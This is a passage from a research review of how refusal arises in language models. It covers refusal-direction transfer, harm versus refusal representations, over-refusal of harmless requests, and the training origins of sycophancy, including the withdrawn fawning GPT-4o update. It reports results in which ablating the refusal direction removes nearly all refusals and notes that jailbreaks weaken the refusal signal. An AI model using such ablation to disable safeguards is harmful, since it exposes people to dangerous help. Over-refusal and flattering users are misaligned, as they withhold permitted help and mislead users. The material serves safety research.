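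Incompetent refusals are a problem for the 48% figure as well as for LLaMA 1. People on the internet often write that they are sorry but can't help because they don't know the answer, and a keyword count treats that as a refusal. Du and colleagues removed some of the ambiguity by comparing harmful with harmless requests on the base model of Llama 3.1 8B. It refused 21% of the harmful requests and only 1% of the harmless ones, so it wasn't declining at random. However, the harmful requests include some for instructions for making explosives, which most people couldn't supply even if they wanted to, while the harmless ones are mostly everyday tasks. A better control would be innocent requests that are equally hard for an ordinary person to fulfil.

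### Moving the base model's direction forward

Du and colleagues ran the forward test with the Llama 3.1 8B base model and two models post-trained from it. These were Meta's Instruct model and the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute trained on different data. They ablated a direction on harmful requests and counted the refusals that remained, and they added it on harmless requests and counted the refusals that appeared.

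| Model | Direction used | Harmful requests refused after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 21% | 1% |
| Base | its own | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | none | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | its own | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | base model's | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | none | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | its own | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT model's | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | base model's | 95% | 8% |

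Ablating the Instruct model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while ablating the base model's direction cut them only to 95%. Adding the base model's direction made the Instruct model refuse 8% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for its own direction. The two directions also had a very low cosine similarity. Du and colleagues concluded that post-training changes the refusal direction.

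However, adding the base model's direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, while it made the base model itself refuse 59%. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model may be easier to steer toward refusal, and that the DPO training behind Instruct may have reduced this tendency. But Meta didn't build Instruct from the SFT model, a Tülu checkpoint. The two models differ in their supervised data and much else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of DPO.

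Ablation in the SFT model is also a poor test of the base model's direction. Ablating even the SFT model's own direction removed only about a fifth of its refusals, so the failure of the base model's direction is weak evidence against it.

The SFT model's direction also affects refusal in Instruct, even though different developers post-trained the two models. Removing it cut Instruct's refusals from 98% to 36%, and adding it made Instruct refuse nearly every harmless request. Perhaps both training runs drew on something in the shared base model that Du and colleagues' extraction missed, or perhaps both developers trained on similar refusals, which produced similar directions.

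Du and colleagues repeated the forward test on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. It failed again in Gemma, where ablating the base model's direction reduced the chat model's refusals only from 98% to 87%. They describe Qwen as a failure too, but ablating the base model's direction there cut the chat model's refusals from 85% to 13%, not far from the 4% achieved with the chat model's own direction. Adding the base direction worked less well, producing refusals on 27% of harmless requests, compared with 68% for the chat model's direction. At least one base model therefore has a direction that its chat version's refusals depend on.

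Some directions from base models do work in instruction-tuned models. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the close match that Du and colleagues found for truthfulness on statements about cities held across all six of their sets of statements, and the scores never differed by more than 0.04. A classifier built from the base model's direction labelled Instruct's activations with an accuracy within 4 percentage points of one built from Instruct itself. Steering results in Mistral 7B showed the same pattern.

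This makes refusal look like a real exception, although the two tests differ in ways that favour truthfulness. In the truthfulness test, every model received the same plain prompt with four solved examples and answered "TRUE" or "FALSE", which base models can do. In the refusal test, the post-trained models received prompts in their official chat templates, while the base model received prompts in a plain imitation of one. This difference in format may explain some of the gap between the refusal directions.

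### Why transfer can succeed in one direction only

Gemma 2 9B is the most useful case because researchers have tested the refusal direction from both its base and chat versions in the other version. The chat model's direction works in the base model, but the base model's direction largely fails in the chat model. The first result suggests that the refusal mechanism predates safety training, and the second suggests that it is new. Both can be true if refusal has two parts, one that moves the activations when a request is harmful and a later one that turns the moved activations into words of refusal.

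In a hypothetical example, a model's activations have two coordinates. Later layers produce a refusal when the first exceeds 4, while the second carries information about topic that has no effect on refusal. Harmless requests leave both coordinates at 0. In the base model, harmful requests move the activations to (1, 6), mostly changing the topic coordinate, so the model answers. In the chat model, they move the activations to (8, 1), so it refuses.

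Subtracting the means gives (1, 6) as the base model's direction and (8, 1) as the chat model's. Their cosine is about 0.29. Four interventions then follow:

- Adding (8, 1) to a harmless request in the base model gives a first coordinate of 8, and the base model refuses. Backward transfer succeeds.
- Adding (1, 6) to a harmless request in the chat model gives a first coordinate of 1, and the model still answers. Forward transfer fails.
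- Ablating the base model's direction from a harmful request in the chat model changes (8, 1) to about (7.6, −1.3). The first coordinate is still well above 4, so the model still refuses.
- If a different post-trained model refused as soon as the first coordinate exceeded 0.5, adding (1, 6) would make it refuse harmless requests, but ablating (1, 6) would still not stop it from refusing harmful ones.

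The last line reproduces the odd pattern in the SFT model, where adding the base direction induced refusals but ablating it did not remove them. If an activation lies along the chat model's direction, and the base model's direction has cosine $c$ with it, ablating the base direction leaves a share $1 - c^2$ of the original component. With a cosine of 0.3, 91% remains. Ablating a poorly aligned direction is therefore almost certain to fail, but adding one can still work if the added vector is large enough, as with the early persona directions.

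Success in the backward direction is therefore evidence that the later part, from activation to words, existed before post-training. But a strong push could directly raise the probability of a first word such as "Sorry", and the rest of the sentence would follow because such sentences usually continue that way. The base model would then be completing a familiar phrase, and would not need any link between refusing and harm to do so.

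When the base model's direction fails to transfer forward, post-training may have changed how harmful requests move the activations, as in the example, or the researchers may only have extracted a poor direction from the base model. The second explanation is a real possibility for Llama 3.1, because ablating the base direction in the base model itself reduced refusals only from 21% to 17%, so the direction didn't capture what caused most of them.

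The pattern is also the reverse of Ward and colleagues' backtracking result, in which the representation came from pretraining but affected behaviour only after fine-tuning. In Gemma, the effect on behaviour seems to come from pretraining, and post-training seems to change what activates it.

### Chatbot text in the pretraining data

A more basic objection is that safety training may already have influenced these base models. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and people had posted many of its conversations online before Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out. A model pretrained on those conversations could refuse because it is imitating a chatbot, in which case its refusals would come from another model's safety training even though they appeared before its own.

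Developers can also introduce such text deliberately. Alibaba trained Qwen 2 partly on instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. Sceptics suspect it did the same for Qwen 1.5, whose base model handles the chat template easily. That would explain why Qwen showed the best forward transfer in Du and colleagues' tests. For Gemma 2, Google filtered unsafe material out of the pretraining text. This removes documents in which someone asks for something harmful and gets it, which makes a refusal relatively more likely even though filtering adds no refusals.

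Even a small amount of contamination can have an effect, because researchers usually test base models with prompts that look like a chat. Suppose one document in a million is a chatbot transcript, and one in ten million is some other text laid out as turns between a user and an assistant. A model that has learned these frequencies should assign a probability of 10/11, or 91%, to a prompt in that layout being a chatbot transcript. It would then refuse about as often as the chatbots do in the transcripts in its training data.

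Meta collected LLaMA 1's pretraining data before ChatGPT existed, and the base model still refused about half of the harmful requests, so chatbot text in the pretraining data can't account for all base-model refusal. But LLaMA 1 was also the model whose refusals sounded incompetent, were hard to remove by ablation, and had the least in common with those of its chat version. The older data seem to produce a different kind of refusal, and the smooth transfer in Qwen and Gemma may depend on chatbot text. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes only repeats the request, so the age of its data is not the only possible reason for these differences.

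Pythia 12B is a cleaner case. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained it on the Pile, a public collection of text from 2020. When the prompt format only labeled the user and the assistant, Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests and often answered the others with nonsense. With Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful, detailed and polite artificial intelligence assistant, it refused all of them. The selection view predicts this kind of change, because the prompt changes only the description of the character. But many of these refusals were also incompetent, and a model that refused every request, harmful or not, would score 100% too. Without the refusal rate for harmless requests, the result doesn't show that Pythia refuses requests because they are harmful.

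Public training data make it possible to measure the contamination. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) compared Pythia with OLMo 2, whose pretraining text includes some assistant transcripts, and counted stock chatbot denials of consciousness in the data for each training stage. These phrases were almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the much smaller set of SFT conversations, which for OLMo 2 amounts to roughly 0.6 billion tokens against 4 trillion. This suggests that OLMo 2 learned how assistants describe themselves mainly in post-training. Refusals of harmful requests could have a different origin, because people were declining to help with crimes long before chatbots existed but rarely had reason to write that they were only a language model.

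Pretraining can teach refusal if the data contain enough of it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, turned harmful prompts into dialogues that end in a refusal and included them in the pretraining text, along with material on moral education and tags that mark harmful passages. The share of attacks that succeeded against their models fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. They also filtered the data and changed how the model generates text, so the dialogues account for only part of the drop. Still, their work shows that a base model, though it has only been pretrained, may already have been trained on refusals. A direct test of the contamination objection would pretrain two models identically, except that one model's data would exclude assistant transcripts, then compare how they refuse and whether their refusal directions transfer.

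### Refusal at successive OLMo checkpoints

The OLMo models avoid some of these problems because the Allen Institute has published both the data and the intermediate checkpoints. In the case study of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 described earlier, Labunets found a working refusal direction from SFT onwards but not in the base model. The base model refused hardly any of the 60 harmful requests, while the SFT checkpoint and the three later ones refused nearly all of them. Ablating the direction had a much larger effect from DPO onwards, although its orientation barely changed, so the later stages seem to have made refusal more dependent on it.

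The OLMo 2 base model barely refused, even though its pretraining text contains assistant transcripts, so some exposure to such transcripts is evidently not enough to make a small base model refuse. Size alone doesn't explain why it refused so little, since the Qwen 1.5 base model has half as many parameters and did refuse.

The result is weaker evidence about whether a refusal direction exists in the base model. Labunets tested directions by ablating them, and ablation can't lower a refusal rate that is already close to zero. In Llama 3.1's base model, ablation also had little effect, but adding the same direction raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. An addition test on OLMo 2's base model could reveal a similar capacity. As Labunets points out, the checkpoints also differ in data and objective, so the comparison shows when the change happened but not which part of SFT caused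 it.

Newer evidence from a larger model also favours a late origin for refusal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, extracted refusal directions from the base and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 7B and found a cosine of 0.155 between them. That is about twice the value expected for matched random directions, so the base model has a weak precursor. However, ablating one of the two directions would leave almost 98% of the component along the other. By contrast, a set of directions for moral content was nearly complete by the end of pretraining. SFT rotated it by about 40 degrees, and later stages did not rotate it further.

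Noise doesn't explain the low cosine. Reblitz-Richardson repeatedly split the requests in half and extracted a direction from each half, and the two directions agreed almost perfectly in both models. This partly addresses the worry that directions are extracted poorly from base models. But a stable direction may still not be the one that makes the base model refuse, since harmful and harmless requests differ in much besides harm. The evidence is also geometric, which means it compares directions without testing how they affect behavior. A low cosine doesn't rule out an effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that early persona directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 could still steer the finished Olmo 3.

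Reblitz-Richardson also tracked the precursor through 13 checkpoints from the last stage of pretraining. Its cosine similarity with the final refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so the base model was not getting closer to the assistant's refusal mechanism as pretraining ended. But all 13 checkpoints come after midtraining, by which point Olmo 3 had already been trained on a good deal of instruction data. The checkpoints therefore can't show whether the precursor came from that data or from ordinary human text.

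Even if SFT builds the working direction, the result depends on the base model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to two copies of each of 75 separately pretrained base models with 1 billion parameters, with the training examples in a different order for each copy. They then recorded which jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a refusal) succeeded against each copy. Two copies of the same base model failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for two base models pretrained on the same data from different random starting points.

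Refusal therefore depends partly on pretraining, but what it inherits may have little to do with concepts learned from human writing. Changing the pretraining data as well lowered the correlation only a little further, to 0.779. Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with the same starting weights and order of text. After safety training, the repeats agreed with the original and with each other barely more than runs from different random starting points did. Much of what a model inherits therefore seems to depend on chance differences between runs, including small variations in how the hardware carries out arithmetic, which contain no information about what people consider wrong.

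## What the refusal direction represents

A direction that controls refusal could represent a judgement that the request is harmful, a decision to decline for any reason, or just a push towards the words that usually open a refusal. The difference of means that Arditi and colleagues used can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the harmful requests are also the ones a chat model declines with phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

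The three readings lead to different predictions. If the direction represents harm, adding it should change the model's answer when someone asks whether a request is harmful. If it represents declining, it should also affect whether the model declines for other reasons, such as not knowing the answer. If it pushes the model towards stock words, it should produce those words even where they don't amount to a refusal. The readings also suggest different origins. A model could learn the concepts of harm and declining in pretraining, because people often write about both. A habit of opening with one particular phrase more likely comes from post-training examples.

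### Harm and refusal at different positions

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to separate harm from refusal. Llama 2's chat template places a marker after the user's request, and without that marker the model often stops refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template markers.

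At each position they computed one cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered. They then looked at the model's mistakes, where harm and refusal come apart:

| Request | Nearer cluster at the end of the request | Nearer cluster after the template markers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
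| Harmless, but the model refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

Activations at the end of the request cluster by whether the request is harmful, while activations after the markers that follow it cluster by whether the model refuses or complies. The difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the end of the request gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between this direction and the refusal direction is only about 0.1.

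Adding either direction made Qwen 2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates can't show that the two directions have different roles. Zhao and colleagues designed a "reply inversion" test to check for a difference. They gave the model a user's request, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. "No" then means that the request is harmless, which reverses the usual link between harm and refusal.

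When a user wants to bake a cake, the model answers "No", meaning that the request is harmless. Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally leaves it at "No". When a user wants to make a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". This second case is stronger evidence that the refusal direction doesn't represent harm, because a direction that did should push the answer toward "Certainly".

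A reader of Zhao and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong objected to the word "refusal", because a model that answers "No" to a question has still answered it rather than declined to. The reader argued that if steering along the refusal direction mostly produces "No", it has failed to produce a refusal, which undermines the claim that the direction mediates refusal.

Zhao and colleagues largely accepted the point. They replied that the name is a functional description, and that the direction may work in a shallower way, by eliciting tokens that carry the meaning of refusal in a given context. The reader then asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No". Zhao and colleagues expected that the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer something like "No".

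This test is strong evidence against the harm reading, but it can't settle whether the direction represents declining or only a family of negative openings. The direction leads to "Sorry" in one prompt and "No" in another, so it isn't tied to a single word and may represent something like a negative reply. Arditi and colleagues' edited model could still repeat a refusal when told to, so a model doesn't need the direction to produce the stock words.

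Other researchers have found a similar separation. *HARC* (2026) reports it in five model families, with the two directions furthest apart in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a multilingual model's activations differed only weakly between harmful and harmless requests, with the difference peaking at layer 9. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was almost at right angles to that difference at every layer, and its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Activations usually grow with depth, so part of that increase probably has nothing to do with refusal.

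The causal result has replicated less consistently. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the reply inversion test on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, and adding a harm direction flipped 33% of its answers. The same method flipped 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, but it flipped none when Reblitz-Richardson added the harm direction at the same strength as a random control direction.

Whether the cosine is low also depends on how one builds the directions. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of 0.16 between the harm direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction from a later position. When both directions came from the end of the request, the cosine was 0.98, because they were built from overlapping sets of requests. Zhao and colleagues' separation depends on choosing positions and requests for which harm and refusal differ, so the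 model's mistakes are more informative than the cosine.

Harmless requests that sound dangerous show how the two could come apart during processing. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, plotted the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat in two dimensions. Such requests stood apart from harmful ones at layer 13 but increasingly overlapped with them in deeper layers. At layer 11 of another model, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found wrongly refused requests lying among those the model answered. In the middle layers, then, a model may still have the information that a request is harmless, even though later layers go on to produce a refusal. (A two-dimensional plot can hide a separation that survives in other dimensions, so the information may not disappear later either.)

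Some jailbreaks seem to exploit the same gap by weakening the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely intact. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from Qwen 2's harmfulness clusters. It correctly classified 75% of prompts that use persuasion to get past a refusal, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier.

### How much refusal depends on moral judgement

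Even if a model represents harm and refusal separately, refusal might still depend on an earlier judgement of harm. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in Olmo 3 with 42 pairs of similar requests that call for opposite moral judgements. The method replaces part of the activation on one request with the matching part from the other, then measures how far this moves the model along the refusal direction and along a direction for moral approval or disapproval.

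Replacing the whole activation sets the maximum effect. Reblitz-Richardson then restricted the replacement to a growing number of directions for moral content, and recorded what share of the full effect remained:

| Directions replaced | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Adding more moral content kept changing the model's moral judgement but stopped affecting refusal after three directions. Replacing a single harm direction had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, as much as any of the larger replacements. So refusal in Olmo 3 seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm rather than on most of what the model represents about right and wrong. About three quarters of what affected refusal lay outside the moral directions, and the experiment doesn't identify what that is.

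The sample is small, and the confidence interval for a related comparison of the two effects includes zero. Olmo 3 also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a test of harmful intent, so there is little refusal to explain.

In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the moral directions had nearly the same effect on refusal (0.85) as on judgement (0.79), and the harm direction alone accounted for 0.59. Ablating Llama's refusal direction also reduced its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while ablating random directions hardly changed it. In Olmo 3, ablating the refusal direction had little effect on moral judgement. Yet the cosine between the refusal and judgement directions was about as low in Llama (0.08) as in Olmo 3 (0.10). Even when two directions are almost at right angles, then, each can affect the behaviour linked to the other through later layers.

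GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can test whether its refusals respond to reasons. Reblitz-Richardson began the model's reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was harmful, and the model refused in all seven cases. An argument that a request was innocent led it to comply with six of ten requests it had been refusing. This is what we would expect if refusal were a decision based on reasons, and it is hard to explain as a reflex to alarming words in the request. However, the planted arguments may contain phrases that usually come before a refusal. Random directions also moved about as much as the refusal direction in one case out of five, so the result is better evidence about the model's behaviour than about what that direction represents.

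### Different reasons for declining

Assistants also decline for reasons unrelated to harm, such as lacking information, lacking an ability like transcribing audio, or being asked a question that treats them as a person. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. If declining were a single concept, we might expect these directions to coincide.

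The refusal directions for different kinds of request don't all point the same way. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92, but a general safety direction had a cosine of only 0.13 with the one for incomplete requests. The directions for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that sound dangerous had a cosine of −0.06.

Joad and colleagues compared the directions' effects on 200 prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. At the strongest setting, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 98% of the harmful prompts and at least 88% of the harmless ones. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced statements that Gemma isn't human, the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions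 of confusion, and others produced moral objections or professional disclaimers.

Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as a single control over whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in how they make it refuse. The similarity is partly a ceiling effect, though, because the model refuses nearly everything at that strength. The directions differed more in Llama at the strongest setting, where the one for incomplete requests produced refusals on only 65% of harmful prompts, compared with 97% or more for most of the others.

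The directions differ more clearly when they are ablated. In Gemma, removing the direction for hate speech or crime eliminated refusals of harmful requests. Removing any of the four directions for incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported or humanising requests left the refusal rate between 34% and 45%, not far below the original 50%. These four directions can make the model refuse, but its safety refusals don't depend much on them. This is expected, because their cosines with the general safety direction are low (0.13 to 0.31). In Llama, removing any of the directions still left the refusal rate for harmful requests at 35% or higher, so that model may have several routes to refusal.

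Joad and colleagues also used an SAE to look for features shared across categories. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features whose activity best distinguished refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. Depending on the layer, between 421 and 591 of Gemma's 16,384 features appeared in all 11 lists. This may overstate the real overlap. Only a limited number of features are likely to be active at a single template marker, so lists of 1,000 would share many entries even if the reasons for refusing had little in common.

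Several of these shared features got a label about harm when the example texts came from a dataset of unsafe requests, and a label about the model's abilities when the texts came from a dataset of unsupported requests. The label therefore depends on which examples are used. A feature active on both datasets may represent refusal in general, or something with no everyday name.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison of just two reasons for refusal, lack of knowledge and safety, in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, keeping the topic and wording nearly the same within each set. For example, one prompt might ask how to find the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, which the model can't answer, and another might ask about a real person whose privacy the model should protect. Each of these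 two prompts has a control with a target the model can properly answer questions about.

Subtracting the controls gives a direction for each kind of refusal. In six models, the two directions had a cosine between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most, which was a quarter to halfway through the network. Son and colleagues then split each unit vector into a part along the line midway between the two and a part at right angles to it. If $c$ is the cosine, the lengths of these parts are

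$$\text{shared} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}, \qquad \text{specific} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

With $c = 0.75$, the shared part is 0.94 and the other part is 0.35. The cosine indicates a large overlap, and it is a better guide than the size of the shared part, because even two unrelated directions at right angles would each have a shared part of 0.71.

The overlap between safety and knowledge refusals is asymmetrical. Son and colleagues trained a classifier to separate safety refusals from their controls, and it was right on 81–86% of the knowledge prompts. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals was right on only 58–63% of the safety prompts, although it scored about 95% on knowledge prompts. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the part the two share. The knowledge classifier may also have learned to recognise invented names, which are common in the knowledge prompts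 but don't help classify the safety prompts.

Son and colleagues interpreted each part by feeding it directly into the model's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities. The shared part raised the probability of "sorry" and "regret" and lowered that of "yes", "sure" and "certainly". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" and "based" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Adding one of the specific parts to the activations shifted the reason a model gave towards missing information, and adding the other shifted it towards safety. They describe a process in which the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why.

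Anyone would recognise the distinction between "I don't know" and "I shouldn't", but the part these two kinds of refusal share is harder to interpret. Its link to "sorry" comes from the final layer, where almost any direction that affects the answer will make particular words more likely. The link may not hold in the middle layers, where the overlap is greatest. Both kinds of refusal also tend to begin with an apology, so a large shared part could come from a general decision to decline or from a habit of apologising.

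### How repeated openings could create one direction

Labunets traces the refusal direction to the first word of refusals, and a short derivation shows how this would work. Suppose the correct first token of an answer is $r$, such as the "I" of "I'm sorry". The training loss on that token is $-\log p(r)$, where $p(r)$ is the probability the model gives it. Each token $k$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $w_k$, and the model scores the token by taking the dot product of $w_k$ with the final activation $h$. The change to $h$ that reduces the loss fastest is then proportional to

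$$\Delta h = w_r - \sum_k p(k)\, w_k$$

The second term is the average of the tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities for them. Only this term depends on the request, so the updates for all refusals that begin with the same token share $w_r$.

An invented three-dimensional example shows the effect. "I" has the output vector (2, 0, 0), "Unfortunately" has (0, 2, 0), "Sure" has (0, 0, 1) and "Here" has (0, 0, −1). Before training, the model assigns 70% probability to "Sure" and 30% to "Here" on one harmful request, and the reverse on another. If both refusals start with "I", the updates are (2, 0, −0.4) and (2, 0, 0.4), which point in nearly the same direction. If the second refusal starts with "Unfortunately" instead, its update is (0, 2, 0.4), which is almost at right angles to the first.

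Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank. Stack the updates as the rows of a matrix $M$, with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, whose squares give the amount of movement along each of the matrix's main axes. Then

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

A stable rank of 1 means that all movement is along one line. In the example, it is 1.04 when both refusals start with "I" and 1.93 when they start differently. If a matrix records only the first token of each refusal, its stable rank is 1 divided by the fraction of refusals that start with the most common token. If 80 of 100 refusals start with "I", the stable rank is 1.25, however varied the other 20 first tokens are.

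Training moves activations indirectly, by adjusting weights, and an adjustment made for one request also passes through all the earlier layers. Labunets therefore also measured the activation changes that training produces in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct model. For each harmful request, Labunets took one very small training step on the first token of an answer, recorded how the activation changed, and then restored the weights. Labunets compared these changes with the refusal direction and with the spread of individual harmful requests around it.

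Refusals moved activations along the refusal direction, while both controls, harmful answers and random English words, moved them the opposite way. The stable rank, which measures roughly how many directions a set of vectors is spread across, was between about 1 and 3 both for the changes in activations and for the activations on harmful requests. With 60 requests, it could have been as high as 60. The account therefore predicts the right sign and about the right degree of concentration.

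Two further experiments varied the openings of the responses. In the first, Labunets paired the same 80 harmful requests with refusals whose first words came from a pool of 1 to 16. The stable rank of the calculated updates rose with the size of the pool, in the middle layers as well as at the end. In the second, the fine-tuning on harmless chemistry questions, more varied openings also gave a higher stable rank. Harm can't explain that difference, because the questions were the same each time and none was harmful.

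But the match with the refusal direction is only partial. In the last layer, the changes from training on refusals overlapped more with the spread of refusal activations than the changes from either control did. In layer 7, the source of the direction that best controls refusal, the overlap was lower and depended more on the set of requests than on the kind of answer. The account therefore works best near the output, where a link with particular words is least surprising.

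The opposite signs are also weaker evidence about where the refusal direction came from than they seem. The finished model already tends to refuse harmful requests, so training it on nearly any other first word moves it away from its usual opening. This would happen however the direction arose. The chemistry experiment also started from the finished model, so the new refusals could have used an existing mechanism. Labunets tested one small model in English, considered only the first token, and modelled supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. Showing that repeated openings created the direction would require retraining the base model with varied openings from the start.

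Chen and colleagues provide some independent support from a larger model, Llama 2 7B Chat. They calculated how training on whole answers would change the weights. The changes for different harmful requests were similar to one another and concentrated in a few directions, while those for ordinary requests were more scattered. They too point to the repetitiveness of refusals as a cause.

One comparison helps separate the effect of the request from that of the answer. It paired harmless requests that sound dangerous with helpful answers, then paired the same requests with refusals. The refusals produced changes more like those for harmful requests, so the text of the answer matters. The topic also matters, because even with helpful answers, these requests resembled harmful ones more than ordinary requests did.

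This has a direct consequence for harmless requests. Let $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ be the gradients of the loss for a refusal and for a helpful answer to the same harmless request, and let $\bar g$ be the average gradient for harmful requests with refusals. After one small training step of size $\eta$ on the harmful requests, the log-odds of refusing the harmless one change by about

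$$\eta\, (g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}}) \cdot \bar g$$

This is positive whenever $\bar g$ is more closely aligned with the refusal than with the helpful answer, and Chen and colleagues found that it is. What the model learns from harmful requests then also affects how it responds to harmless ones, even if every training label is correct. When they removed the concentrated directions from the updates for dangerous-sounding harmless requests, Llama 2 answered 72% of the questions in a difficult test set, compared with 66% after ordinary fine-tuning. The gain was modest, and there was none on another test set, so the concentration of updates probably explains only part of the problem.

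### Human concepts and traces of the training text

The harmfulness signal at the end of the request is the best candidate for a human concept. In some models it changes the answer to a plain question about harm. Zhao and colleagues found that it varies with the type of risk, as we would expect if it reflected the request's content, and that it hardly changed when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. Refusal directions are more consistent across types of risk, so they could represent a single decision to decline, or just a stock phrase used for every kind of harm.

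Even the harmfulness signal needs checking against simpler cues, such as vocabulary. In the exploratory report *Harmfulness Directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace scored how well directions in Olmo 3 7B rank harmful requests above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The directions scored about 0.9 almost from the start of pretraining, when the network could hardly have learned anything about harm. When a language model reworded the test requests, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, though scores on the reworded requests rose with further training. Accurate separation can therefore come from vocabulary alone. The reply inversion result is better evidence that the model represents harmfulness as a concept, because it doesn't depend on how accurately a direction separates the requests.

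Models' grounds for refusing also resemble people's. Models distinguish not knowing from being unwilling, and people would recognise most of the refusal styles that Joad and colleagues produced. One exception is chatbots' remarks about not being human, which probably come from assistant text.

The refusal direction mostly captures a common push towards refusing, and this push looks more like a trace of the training text. It can turn a correct "Certainly" into a "No", its shared part favours apologies, and the variety of openings affects how concentrated it is. Kim and Kim's finding that a fixed "Thank you for asking!" made a model nearly as overcautious as a stock refusal did also fits. But a model that had learned to decline from human writing would favour apologies too, because people apologise when they turn someone down.

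Kim and Kim's training sets could help test whether the refusal direction represents declining or little more than a stock phrase. One could train one copy of a base model on stock refusals and another on answers that decline by giving reasons, then apply the first copy's refusal direction to the second. If the second copy then declined harmless requests by giving reasons, as it was trained to, the direction would represent declining. If it began with "I'm sorry" but went on to answer the question, the direction would represent little more than the phrase.

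## When agreement with the user appears in training

Researchers usually blame sycophancy on preference training, because human raters tend to favour agreement. Some of the evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma and colleagues tracked a 52-billion-parameter assistant through reinforcement learning. The assistant increasingly tailored its feedback and factual answers to the user's views, but how often it repeated users' mistakes showed no clear trend.

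In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because users found it fawning. According to the news report *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI said it had overtrained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other reward signals that had limited flattery.

Preference training can evidently make a model more sycophantic, but it may be amplifying an existing tendency. Early tests of base models gave conflicting results. Anthropic researchers reported in 2022 that a large model strongly favoured users' stated opinions before any RLHF. The forum post *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size* describes a similar test on OpenAI's base models. One of them, davinci, agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, where 50% is neutral, and a small change to the prompt raised this only to 56.7%. A commenter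 suggested that Anthropic's model might not have been a pure base model, because the company's training process at the time could include fine-tuning a model to behave like a polite, helpful assistant before RLHF.

### Sycophancy scores from base model to finished assistant

Yang and colleagues could test the usual explanation more directly, because SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 have public checkpoints from each stage. They used three existing tests:

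- SycEval asks questions about mathematics and medicine. When the model answers correctly, it receives a rebuttal in favour of a wrong answer, which may be a bare assertion or come with an invented citation. The score is the share of rebuttals that change a correct answer to an incorrect one.
- The opinion test gives a short first-person biography that includes an opinion, then asks a question about that opinion with two possible answers. The score is the share of responses that side with the user, and 50% is neutral.
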